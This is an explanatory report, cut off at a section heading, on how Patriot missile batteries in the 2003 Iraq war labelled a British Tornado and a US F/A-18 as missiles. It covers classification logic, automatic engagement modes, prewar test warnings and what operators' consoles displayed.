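# How Patriot consoles labelled friendly aircraft as missiles in the 2003 Iraq war

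## How a Patriot battery found, labelled and engaged a target

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two aircraft from their own side. Early on 23 March, local time, a battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (ARM), which homes in on radar emissions. In early April, Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after labelling a track as a tactical ballistic missile (TBM), a short-range missile that follows a mostly unpowered arc to its target. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted three aircrew killed in the two incidents.

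Both crews thought they were dealing with missiles because of a symbol on a screen, which was the result of a series of steps that started at the radar. Most of what the public can learn about those steps comes from the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, an unclassified field manual published in 1997, six years before the war. The Army upgraded Patriot's radar and software in 1998 and had a further version in service by 2001, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so a button or a screen may well have changed by 2003. The steps probably still came in the same order, since *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes much the same sequence. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

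### The battery and its crew

The battery is the unit that fires the missiles. It has one radar, up to eight launchers, a generator truck, a set of radio masts and a truck-mounted cabin called the Engagement Control Station (ECS). About 90 soldiers run a battery, but the ECS is the only part with people inside during combat. It sends commands to the other equipment by cable and radio.

The radar's flat face holds 5,161 small elements, and the computer steers the beam by adjusting the signal at each one instead of turning a dish. A single radar can therefore search, track, send friend-or-foe queries and guide missiles, jobs that older systems split among several radars, but it covers only a limited sector of sky. The U.S. Army warned planners that the radar detects aircraft at shorter range when it is set to search for ballistic missiles. A battery using that setting would have less warning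 of an approaching aircraft.

Each launcher is a trailer that holds either four PAC-2 missiles or sixteen of the newer, smaller PAC-3s. Crews fired both types in 2003. Commands from the ground guide a PAC-2 close to its target, where it explodes. A PAC-3 has to hit its target, so it uses its own small radar for the last stretch. It then homes on whatever that radar finds, which may not be the object the ground radar reported.

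Two operators sit in the ECS, each at a console. According to CSIS, the tactical control officer approves targets and confirms that the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a unit may fire, allow the shot. The tactical control assistant carries out the launch commands. Another soldier handles communications with headquarters and the other batteries. The weapons control computer processes the radar data and prepares what the consoles display. In 1997 it ran at no more than 6 megahertz.

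The battalion's Information and Coordination Central (ICC) is a cabin much like the ECS, where a tactical director and an assistant oversee up to six Patriot batteries. The ICC gathers tracks from its own batteries, neighbouring units and higher headquarters. It works out which tracks are the same object and settles disagreements between units about whose aircraft something is. It also chooses which targets to engage, in what order and with which battery, but the manual limits this role to targets other than TBMs, presumably because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the ICC to assign them.

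All this depends on a working link. The console has an "independent" setting for a battery that has only voice contact with its superiors, and an "autonomous" setting for one that has no contact at all. In either condition, the battery loses the data feed from the ICC, so it can't use data from other radars that may have a better view.

### From echo to launch

The following rough outline of an engagement combines accounts from the U.S. Army manual and the chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* in a later Army manual.

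1. The radar sweeps its sector and receives an echo.
2. The computer links successive echoes into a track, its running record of one object that the radar seems to be following. A track can be false from the start: interference can produce one with no real object at the reported place.
3. The computer classifies the track as an aircraft, an ARM, a ballistic missile or some other kind of object. The crew sees the result as a label, a symbol on the console.
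4. The system or the crew identifies the track as friendly, hostile or unknown.
5. The computer works out which hostile tracks are threatening, ranks them in the order in which the battery should engage them, and displays the ranking. Then it either waits for an operator or goes ahead, depending on the mode.
6. The computer sends a launch command to a chosen launcher. The operators have a choice of firing one missile and looking at the result, firing two with a delay between them, or firing two as fast as possible. The radar picks up the missile in flight and begins to guide it.
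7. An operator can still call the shot off. "Hold fire" sends a destruct command to any missile already on its way to that target. "Cease fire" stops the engagement but leaves missiles in the air to fly on.

The steps overlap, and the early ones repeat. The radar keeps updating the track, and the computer can change its classification when the object turns or levels out. A label is therefore based only on the flight so far, and a crew that waits may see it change. But if the object is a missile, waiting leaves less time to intercept it.

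Hawley reduces the first half of the list to two questions, "What is it?" and "Whose is it?", and says the people in the cabin should contribute outside information and context that the radar lacks.

### What it is and whose it is

Classification determines what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a missile. The computer compares the track's flight profile and other characteristics with criteria that engineers have programmed in. Identification determines whether the object is friendly or hostile. An aircraft may reply to a coded radio question or keep to a zone that planners have set aside for friendly traffic, or another unit may already have identified it. Knowing that a track is a jet does not establish whether it is American or Iraqi, so in principle a crew could get either answer right and the other wrong.

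The coded radio question is called IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A ground station or an aircraft sends a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the British inquiry, lists five modes of IFF that can work together or alone. The two that matter in this case are Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and Mode 4, which is encrypted and so much harder for an enemy to fake. A battery needs the right codes to use either mode. Its operators can also query a particular track by hand.

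A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft will also fail to reply if its transponder is broken or the unit querying it lacks the codes. The Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the 2003 war, and noted that many training exercises had shown the same thing.

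A crew that accepts the label "ARM" (anti-radiation missile) has little reason to ask whose missile it is, because anything about to destroy the radar is a threat whoever launched it. The programmed criteria also mixed the question of what an object was with the question of whose it was. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot recognised hostile missiles partly by the lack of an IFF response. A friendly aircraft with dead IFF equipment therefore could not prove that it was friendly, and its silence also made it look more like a missile. Official accounts tend to obscure the difference between the two questions. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to the British Parliament, said that the battery "misidentified" the Tornado as a hostile anti-radiation missile, although the error began one step earlier, in classification.

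### What each label allowed a crew to do

The Army has three general settings, called weapons control statuses, for when a battery may fire. Under "weapons free" a crew may engage anything it has not positively identified as a friend. Under "weapons tight" it may engage only targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

Weapons tight and weapons hold both forbid a crew to fire on a track that is labelled "unknown aircraft" and has given no IFF reply. If the same track is labelled as an ARM coming straight at the battery, the self-defence exception applies, even under hold, the strictest of the three weapons control statuses. In the Tornado's case, the Ministry of Defence found that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules then in force for ARMs.

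In its doctrine for fast-moving offensives, the U.S. Army named friendly fire as a primary concern and wanted the rules for engaging enemy aircraft to be clear and widely known. It considered the rules for enemy missiles "less critical", though it wanted them to be clear too. This distinction makes sense when targets are labelled correctly, because ballistic missiles carry no crew. But it makes the safeguards for aircrew depend on classification, because the rules written to protect aircraft no longer apply once the computer labels an aircraft as a missile.

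Patriot's orders in 2003 made the label matter even more. The Defense Science Board described the system's role as defence against tactical ballistic missiles (TBMs) and self-defence against anti-radiation missiles (ARMs). Patriot had no assigned air defence role, although up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four coalition nations were deployed. The 1997 manual describes a similar arrangement, the "pure TBM" defence, in which a battery engages aircraft only when higher authority directs it to and only if doing so does not distract from killing missiles.

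Coalition aircraft still flew through the radars' sectors. Under these orders, crews left anything labelled as an aircraft to others, even if it was unidentified, and acted only on the two missile labels. Mistaking a missile for an aircraft could lead to the loss of the battery or the place it was defending, while mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile put it in a category that crews were there to shoot at.

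### Modes and launcher states

The operator's role in a launch depends on the engagement mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. CSIS describes Patriot as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision requiring a human, which is a fair description of semi-automatic mode but not of automatic mode.

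The U.S. Army told its planners to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode. The system was designed for this, and operators have very little time to decide anything once the computer has classified a target as a ballistic missile. Hawley is generally critical of automatic mode, but he agrees that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for people to work through by hand. He objects that the mode, which Patriot's designers adapted from an older anti-missile system, is close to all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the computer. Both he and the manual refer to an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, which suggests that a battery could leave those to the computer and let its crew decide on other targets. An "engage hold" button lets an operator forbid automatic launches against one chosen track, but it helps only if the operator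 already doubts that track.

The launchers have a switch of their own. From the ECS an operator can put each one in "standby" or in "operate", which Hawley calls "ready". A launcher on standby will not fire. The mode and the launcher state are separate controls, and together they give four combinations:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
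| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In the bottom row, a battery in automatic mode with its launchers on standby is safe only while they stay on standby. If the computer already holds a track that it has classified as a ballistic missile, an order to bring the launchers to ready is in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher will fire. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only be a precaution. According to Hawley, after the Tornado was lost, batteries put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing, apparently because commanders wanted to check again before any missile was launched. The F/A-18 was lost under that arrangement.

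## Why crews trusted the automatic labels before the war

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. By 2003 batteries were routinely using that mode against ballistic missiles, and the prevailing belief was that the computer would not confuse a missile with an aircraft. The fullest public account of the change comes from Hawley, who worked on the early development studies and returned to Patriot after the two shootdowns. Parts of it are his own recollections of events decades earlier.

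### An inheritance from Safeguard

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous anti-aircraft missile system. Automatic mode was a much bigger step, so Hawley once asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where its logic had come from. The engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic missile system to enter service, which the US deployed only briefly in the 1970s.

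Safeguard was designed to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person authorised it to start, the computer did most of the remaining work. Hawley considers that design reasonable for its purpose. No friendly aircraft fly at that height, and in a nuclear war the people in charge would tolerate a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower down, where aircraft, drones and cruise missiles share the sky and are easier to mistake for one another.

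Hawley calls Patriot's logic in that setting "brittle", meaning that it applies fixed rules that handle the cases its designers foresaw but have little capacity for ambiguous ones. If an aircraft meets the criteria for a missile, the console labels it a missile. The operators then have to catch the error, which they can do only if they have the time and expertise.

The Safeguard story rests on Hawley's memory of a single remark by an unnamed engineer. It concerns engagement logic, the part of the program that runs the battle once there are targets. Hawley does not claim that Patriot's criteria for telling missiles from aircraft also came from Safeguard. The Safeguard origin may help explain why Patriot could fire on a wrong label without human approval, but not why the label was wrong.

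From the beginning, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal mode. Hawley's early studies supported the opposite view, at least for fighting aircraft, and the 1984 guidance followed it. Automatic mode stayed in the system because it was already available and a mostly automatic defence might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

### The lesson the Army took from 1991

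The Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds, and they shot down no friendly aircraft. The news agency UPI (2003) reported that Patriot units had been under "weapons hold", the strictest of the three weapons control statuses.

There may have been some narrow escapes. Hawley mentions several "close calls" in automatic mode involving classification or identification errors, but he calls the reports anecdotal and gives no dates or units. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which cites no source, says that friendly electronic-warfare aircraft testing their equipment on the way north set off a hostile response from Patriot batteries. These could be the same events. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) mentions friendly-fire engagements in the Gulf wars,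 "particularly" the second, which might suggest that the first had some too, but no other account supports that reading.

Patriot came out of the 1991 Gulf War with an excellent reputation. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, predicted that historians would call it "the key" to the campaign, according to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war. The Army initially claimed 45 intercepts out of 47 Scuds targeted. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the Army later cut the claim to 24, and that the physicist Theodore Postol found no destroyed warheads in video of 28 cases. Congress's auditors concluded in 1992 that strong evidence supported only about 9 percent of the claimed intercepts.

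CBS News' *60 Minutes* report *The Patriot Flawed?* adds that in 1991 some Patriots had fired at missiles that did not exist. If so, the problem of false tracks was at least 12 years old when crews met it in Kuwait. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's record, told the programme that the Army admitted knowing about some problems but saw no point in publicising them because it would only help the enemy. He said the Army's position was that it would fix them in the normal course of improving the product.

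The public verdict was that automatic mode had worked, and Hawley thinks the Army believed it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes a culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He says the paper's unattributed quotations come from the classified reports of the boards that investigated the shootdowns, so the phrase is apparently theirs, and the Army's own investigators seem to have reached the same view. But they reached it after two aircraft had been shot down, which may have made them more likely to see excessive trust as a cause.

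### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on an automation project for the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. After reading research on how people perform alongside automated systems, he became convinced that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. By his own account, he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. He then wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation: Lessons for Air Defense Command and Control*, but did not publish it at the time. After the 2003 war he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

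Hawley is the only witness to those conversations, and the 1992 text itself is not public. A report under the same title appeared in 2005, but by then he and his co-authors knew about the shootdowns. The best check on his prewar argument is an Army research note, Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*. In it he names Patriot as a system whose operators had become supervisors of a computer. He warns that operators who only watch lose their grasp of the situation, so they are slow to notice when something is wrong. They also get out of practice and may fumble when they have to step in. He expected these problems to show most at critical moments and when the pace of operations was high.

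That is a fair description of what went wrong in 2003, and it was in print nine years earlier. But the note is milder than the warning Hawley remembers. He called automation essential to air defence because there was too little time for anything else, and he asked for a low-cost simulator to study the problem. His statement of the problem covers inattentive and unpractised operators, but not aircraft labelled as missiles. Few people can have read the note, since the Army sent it to its technical archive and gave it no other primary distribution.

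### What the tests showed

Patriot crews had been "shooting down" friendly aircraft in exercises for years. UPI, citing a thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major, reported that in the 1988 exercise Green Flag, Patriot batteries fired simulated missiles at half of the friendly fighters that strayed into their zones when radio and IFF were jammed. When IFF was working, the figure was 6 percent. A joint test in August 1993 put aircraft and air-defence missiles in the same crowded airspace, and the National Research Council later called the simulated losses "unacceptably high".

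The pattern continued until shortly before the war. CBS News reported simulated friendly fire in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, including one case in which real missiles would have destroyed all four F-16s in a formation. The US military's Joint Forces Command confirmed to Boese (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that simulated friendly fire occurred in two of the exercises. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, and more "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces" followed in April 2002.

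Most of this evidence does not show whether the computer would label an aircraft as a missile. Green Flag measured only identification, and the public descriptions of the later exercises do not separate the two errors. The two errors also need different remedies. UPI describes a 1995 simulation study in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. In that study, waiting 60 seconds before firing would have cut friendly-fire losses by 86 percent without letting any more enemies through. A crew that believes a ballistic missile is incoming cannot wait that long, because it has only seconds to respond.

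The public evidence on classification itself is one sentence from 2007, in which Hawley wrote that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's automated engagement logic to be prone to misclassifying tracks. He had read the old test reports and the boards' findings, so he was in a position to know, but he doesn't give dates or error rates, or say which objects the system confused. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational test office for most of the 1990s, was less definite. He told Boese in April 2003 that the radar was good enough to tell an aeroplane from a missile, but that it was "not so clear" whether the software used the radar's information properly.

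### Why the knowledge went nowhere

Hawley blames several groups, including his own. The developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and ways of recognising aircraft that send no reply, and did not fully address the misclassification problem in their software upgrades. Patriot's users accepted this lack of urgency after 1991. Coyle gave CBS News a similar explanation, saying that the focus was on hitting the target and that friendly fire got less money and attention.

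The specialists who assessed how soldiers worked with the equipment focused on controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. Hawley points out that operators unfamiliar with a new function often "don't know what they don't know", so asking them was a poor way to find the function's weaknesses. When a test revealed a human error, it was usually called an isolated training issue that a school or unit could fix later, but most of these issues were never fixed.

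Hawley says nobody ever tested the underlying assumption that operators would make up for the software's known weakness in classifying tracks. That assumption was also hard to reconcile with their training, tactics and standing procedures, which did not include information about the weakness. He leaves open whether the units never heard about the problem or heard and did little. The Army had meanwhile reduced its crews' experience level and the amount of training they received, and its own board later criticised the remaining training as rote drill.

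The last round of testing could not have revealed faults that arose when several batteries shared tracks. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported after the war that the initial operational test of the newest Patriot version had only one flight simulator, and so could exercise only one battery at a time. In its annual report for 2003, the office also worried that troops might receive weapons without knowing their tested limits. It said testers had acted to inform troops about systems such as PAC-3, but did not say whether any Patriot crew had heard from them before the invasion.

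### False missiles in Jordan and Kuwait

In the months before the invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan began to see false tracks of enemy missiles. Douglas (2003), in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a paper from the Army's air defence school, recorded that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about such "anomalies". According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs (2004) in *Blue On Blue*, word of the false tracks in Jordan did not reach the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have minimised the problem. That report was probably part of the packet of lessons attached to Douglas's paper, in which case the two count as one source, but the Army was describing its own failure.

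In February 2003 Robert Riggs, a reporter for the Dallas television station CBS 11, and two colleagues joined the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait. Soon after they arrived at Camp Virginia, they were in the battalion's operations centre when the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the displays. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Soldiers in the room told the team that they had just nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

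This is the only known pre-war case in Kuwait in which a missile label nearly led to the loss of a particular friendly aircraft, and the account comes entirely from Riggs's team. The rules for embedded reporters kept them from broadcasting it at the time. Riggs repeated the story on *60 Minutes*, so that broadcast is not independent confirmation. He saw the symbol and heard the shout, but it was the soldiers who said the object was an F/A-18, and he does not explain how the Raytheon employee knew. Riggs is less reliable on things he did not see. For example, his Army sources told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but the British inquiry found that it had been labelled an anti-radiation missile.

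More often, the missiles on the battalion's screens corresponded to no real object. Soldiers and commanders told Riggs they had never seen anything like it before Kuwait. An officer wrote daily reports on the problem and said they went to higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, confronted a Raytheon representative and demanded, "Tell me what's wrong!" Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them.

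### What a crew could believe by 20 March

In these scenes, soldiers in at least one battalion plainly questioned the system, which fits badly with a culture of blind trust. Iraq had apparently fired nothing at Kuwait before the war began on 20 March, so every live ballistic missile label those crews had seen there was wrong. Meanwhile, their general, Howard Bromberg, had told Riggs that he was "very comfortable" with the system's capability, and intelligence briefings were predicting a pre-emptive attack with chemical or other weapons of mass destruction.

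A crew in that battalion could reasonably have believed that some missile labels were false, but it had no good way to tell which ones. Douglas found that soldiers knew very little about the data loaded into Patriot at start-up or how those settings shaped the air battle, so they could hardly use the computer's criteria to work out where it was likely to be wrong. Experience may even have misled them. CBS News reported that the computers usually corrected the false labels on their own, and a soldier who had watched many disappear might well have concluded that a track that stayed on the screen was real.

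Crews elsewhere had less reason for doubt. Riggs was living with a different battery from the one that shot down the Tornado, and it is unknown whether that battery's soldiers had heard about the false tracks. The known pre-war problems also involved only the ballistic missile label. None of these accounts describes an aircraft, or empty sky, being labelled as an anti-radiation missile before the war, so even a well-informed crew would have had little specific reason to distrust that label.

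On 20 March another battery, Delta, shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait. Shortly afterwards, a soldier in its control station told Riggs's team that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

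## What the console showed in 2003

A soldier who doubted a missile symbol had some ways of checking it. At least six years before the war, Patriot's consoles already had a button that showed a track's past path. A common summary of the two shootdowns leaves out these checks and says the crews saw only a category, with no track history or confidence figure. The claim about track history is wrong as it stands. The summary is probably right that there was no confidence figure, although the evidence is mostly that sources don't mention one.

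The Army seems never to have published a full description of the 2003 screens, so any reconstruction has to combine sources of different ages. The 1997 field manual describes each button on the console but gives little detail about what appeared when an operator pressed it. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives much more, but it predates the upgrade against ballistic missiles and describes a system built to fight aircraft. The equipment also kept changing. The computer loaded its programs from tape in 1997, but the Army's handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, from 2000, lists optical disc drives. Riggs is the only eyewitness, and he relied on unnamed soldiers for what happened after he left the battalion.

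### The map and its symbols

Each of the two operators had a screen with an area for pages of text and figures and a map of the radar's sector, where tracks appeared as symbols. Operators used push buttons to choose most of what else the map showed. In 1997 the U.S. Army listed eight map overlays, such as defended areas and terrain that blocked the radar's view, and thirteen options for track information. These options included separate buttons for friendly, unknown and hostile aircraft, and one that added each track's altitude and threat level. Two operators in the same cabin could therefore see different pictures. In 1987 the Army had one operator run the engagements and the other make sure that the battery did not engage friendly aircraft.

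None of the thirteen options mentions missiles. Riggs's reporting makes clear that ballistic missiles (TBMs) had their own symbol, which soldiers recognised at once. The Tornado's label, anti-radiation missile (ARM), implies that ARMs had a distinct symbol too, but the Army's descriptions of the console do not give the shape of either one. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, lists green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. It calls this a "lighting" scheme, so the colours may be those of the lamps in the buttons rather than the symbols. In either case, the colours would show whose object a track was, but not the confidence level of the computer's classification of the object.

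The console also gave alerts. A red lamp on the panel between the operators lit up when higher headquarters passed down a warning of a ballistic missile attack. Other alerts appeared as short messages on the screen, sometimes with an alarm, and the operator pressed a button to erase the message and silence the alarm. In 1987 one alert warned that a target threatened the battery itself, and another appeared when fewer than ten seconds remained to launch in time to protect a defended place. The messages were equally urgent whether or not the console had labelled the target correctly.

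For a track labelled as a TBM, the map also marked the apparent launch point and the expected impact point. Riggs's sources describe both marks for the track that turned out to be the F/A-18. According to Bertuccelli, the officer checked the expected impact point by looking at an ellipse on the display. A computer can calculate both points for a ballistic missile by extending its arc backwards and forwards to the ground, but the same calculation means very little for an aircraft under a pilot's control. Both points would presumably still appear once the computer had labelled an aircraft as a ballistic missile.

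Those points were largely a consequence of the label, but a crew could easily take them as further evidence of a missile. An ellipse expresses uncertainty only about where a missile will land, so it has no meaning if there is no missile.

### Hooking a track

To learn more about a track, an operator had to "hook" it. He moved a cursor across the map with a small pressure-sensitive stick, then pressed the hook key to select a target within a set distance of the cursor. Specialist Terrence Barnes, the tactical control assistant in Echo Battery, told Riggs that he would start by hooking a target to work out whether it was friend or foe.

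In 1997, the operator could do five things with a hooked track: assign it an identity, send it an IFF query, open a page of data about it, display its flight path history, or drop it. In 1987, when the battalion's command post ordered an engagement, the battery's operator hooked the target by acknowledging the alert, without using the stick.

The page of data is probably what Riggs calls "track amplification data". He writes of pressing a tab, but on Patriot a tab was a tabular display, a page of text and figures. His sources told him that this page would show whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs puts the speed of an Iraqi missile at up to three times the speed of sound, so an operator could have used the speed shown to tell a fast ballistic missile from a subsonic jet.

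The rest of the page is harder to reconstruct. In 1987 a page with almost the same name at the battalion's command post listed the batteries tracking the target, the defended place it threatened, and the time left to launch, but the name alone is not enough to establish what the 2003 version contained. *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study of command-centre displays, used the name for a window whose contents were still open to debate, and asked military users and design engineers to rate the importance of each item.

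### The summary, claim by claim

The table lists the information an operator might have wanted about a suspicious track and how strong the evidence is that the console could provide it.

| Information | How the operator got it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Category of object | Symbol already on the map | Documented for TBMs by Riggs, implied for ARMs |
| Altitude and threat level | One button | Documented by the U.S. Army in 1997 |
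| Whether several batteries were tracking it | Indicated by the symbol | Reported by Riggs's unnamed sources |
| Launch and impact points | On the map for a TBM | Reported by Riggs's unnamed sources |
| Current speed | Hook the track, open its data page | Reported by Riggs's unnamed sources |
| Path flown so far | Hook the track, press the history button | Documented by the U.S. Army in 1997 |
| Earlier speeds | Unknown | Silent |
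| Earlier classifications | Unknown | Silent |
| Confidence, or closeness to the category's boundary | No known control | Silent, with absence implied by the list of controls |

The console showed more than a bare category. Operators could see altitude by pressing one button, and a TBM label came with two points on the map. Riggs's sources also said that the symbol on 2 April indicated that several Patriot batteries were tracking the object. They called it a "highly credible" missile symbol, unlike any of the false tracks the crews had seen before. If the sources remembered this correctly, the crews had a rough guide to how far to trust a track, although it was not a confidence figure for the label. Agreement between radars is good evidence that something is there but weaker evidence of what it is, because batteries running the same software could all make the same mistake.

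The threat level could also mislead a crew that took it as a measure of how certain the identification was. In 1987 the U.S. Army defined a target's threat value as the priority of the most important place it threatened. A track with an uncertain identification would therefore rank above a clearly identified one if the first was heading for a vital airfield and the second for a minor depot.

The lists of buttons and the descriptions of what they did don't mention a true confidence figure. This suggests that the console didn't show one, but doesn't prove it, because the Army put the weights and other sensitive details in a classified companion manual, and the data page could have had a field that no public document mentions. But Patriot's designers did know how to account for uncertainty. According to the older manual, for example, a crew entering its radar's position also entered a "confidence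 level" that depended on whether the figures came from a survey or a map.

The other example is closer to the problem of 2003. Some jamming aircraft send back false echoes, which the computer could not always distinguish from an ordinary target. When it could not, it alerted the operator, who hooked the track and called up two traces of signal strength against distance. If the traces looked alike and had the same spacing, the target was probably ordinary, and he typed 0. If the spacing differed, it was probably a jammer, and he typed 1. If he could not tell, he typed 2, and the alert came back every minute. So for this question the operator could look at the underlying signal and was allowed to answer that he didn't know. The Army's descriptions of the console contain no similar step for deciding whether a track was a missile or an aircraft.

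### Why a marginal case looks like a clear one

A computer that sorts objects by thresholds can easily produce a label that shows no doubt. The best public example from Patriot concerns identification rather than classification. To identify a track automatically, the 1987 computer added points when the track behaved like a friend, for example by keeping to a safe corridor, and subtracted points when it behaved like an enemy, for example by entering a prohibited zone. It recalculated the total every few seconds. A high enough total made the track a friend, a somewhat lower one an "assumed friend", and a low enough one a hostile. A track whose total fell between "assumed friend" and hostile was labelled unknown.

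According to the Army's description, the operator saw a track's label but not the point total behind it. A track one point past the threshold for "hostile" would have the same label as a track fifty points past it. The label "assumed friend" indicated some uncertainty, but no public source describes an equivalent label for missiles.

The Army has not published the values the computer used to classify tracks, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the computer labels a track as a missile if it is moving at 300 metres per second or more and diving at 20 degrees or more. It labels everything else as an aircraft.

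| Invented track | Speed (m/s) | Dive angle | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 302 | 21° | Missile |
| B | 700 | 55° | Missile |
| C | 298 | 21° | Aircraft |

An operator sees the same symbol for A and B even though they are very different, while C gets a different label from A despite being almost the same. The computer has all the numbers it needs to tell a narrow pass from a wide one, but it does not show the difference on the screen.

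The difference matters because radar measurements contain errors. Suppose the typical error (one standard deviation) is 5 metres per second for speed and 2 degrees for angle, the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and nothing else is known about the track. The chance that A is really flying at 300 metres per second or more is about 66 percent, and the chance that it is really diving at 20 degrees or more is about 69 percent. The chance that both are true is 0.66 × 0.69, or about 45 percent, compared with practically 100 percent for B. So the computer has labelled A a missile even though A more likely than not fails the computer's own test.

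Even that 100 percent would only mean that B's flight meets the criteria. The probability that B is a missile also depends on how often aircraft fly that way and how many aircraft are around. If ten aircraft met the criteria for every missile that did, ten out of eleven missile labels would be wrong, however far each track was past the thresholds. A display of the margin would therefore not show the probability that the label is right, which would be much harder to display.

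### What the console kept of the past

The common summary is most clearly wrong about flight path history. A 1997 U.S. Army manual lists it among the things an operator could display for an individual target, and nothing suggests that the Army had removed it by 2003. Bertuccelli also describes crews requesting a track's history when they could not identify the track, but this is weak confirmation because he took much of his material from the same manual.

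It is less clear what the operator saw after pressing the button. The name suggests a line on the map through the track's earlier positions, which would reveal turns. The display may not have included speeds or altitudes at those positions. An operator could have noticed a change of speed by keeping the data page open and watching the speed shown there, but no source describes a record of past speeds.

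There is also no public evidence that the system kept a record of earlier classifications. Riggs's sources describe an "unknown" symbol turning into a TBM symbol. An operator watching at that moment could see the label change, but one who had looked away would see only the new label, unless the history function also recorded the old one. The 1987 system did keep a history of identifications and passed it between the battalion and its batteries. Under manual identification, operators at the command post received an alert when new entries arrived.

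In 1987, when an operator dropped a track, the battery's computer discarded everything it held on that target. If the radar found the object again, the battalion's command post could send back its status and identification history, provided another battery had been tracking it in the meantime. A battery with no data link would have had to start again without that history.

### The effort of looking

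Judging by the controls, an operator had to move the cursor, press the hook key and press a button to see either the data page or the flight path. Seeing both took a fourth action. A practised operator could probably do that in a few seconds, but would then have to read the result and decide what it meant.

The page area seems to have held one page at a time, and operators also read the engagement queue there, the computer's ranked list of targets. In automatic mode, the queue displayed the seconds left before the system would fire, so an operator who opened a track's data page might have lost sight of the countdown.

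In 1987 a unit could set an "operator override time" of up to 30 seconds, during which a target stayed on the queue for review before an automatic launch. It is not known whether this delay applied to ballistic missiles in 2003, or what value the units in Iraq and Kuwait had chosen. Bertuccelli, crediting the Army's air and missile defence command, allows the officer between 10 and 60 seconds to verify the launch, the impact point and the target's identity. A crew could have opened both pages in 60 seconds, but would have had little time to think about either in 10.

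The crews also had to know what to look for. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss and asked for the human-factors study after the war, complained of operators' "lack of cognizance" of what their displays presented. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argued in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense* (2006) that crews deciding whether to shoot need "the expertise to understand the significance of the information available to them". A numerical speed reading is useful only to an operator who knows roughly how fast each kind of object flies and has a reason to check the label.

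## The Tornado labelled as an anti-radiation missile

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to act on an anti-radiation missile (ARM) symbol. Its training had not covered false alarms, and it had no data link to its battalion. The fullest public account of that minute is a six-page accident summary that the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004. It condenses the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

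### The flight and the launch

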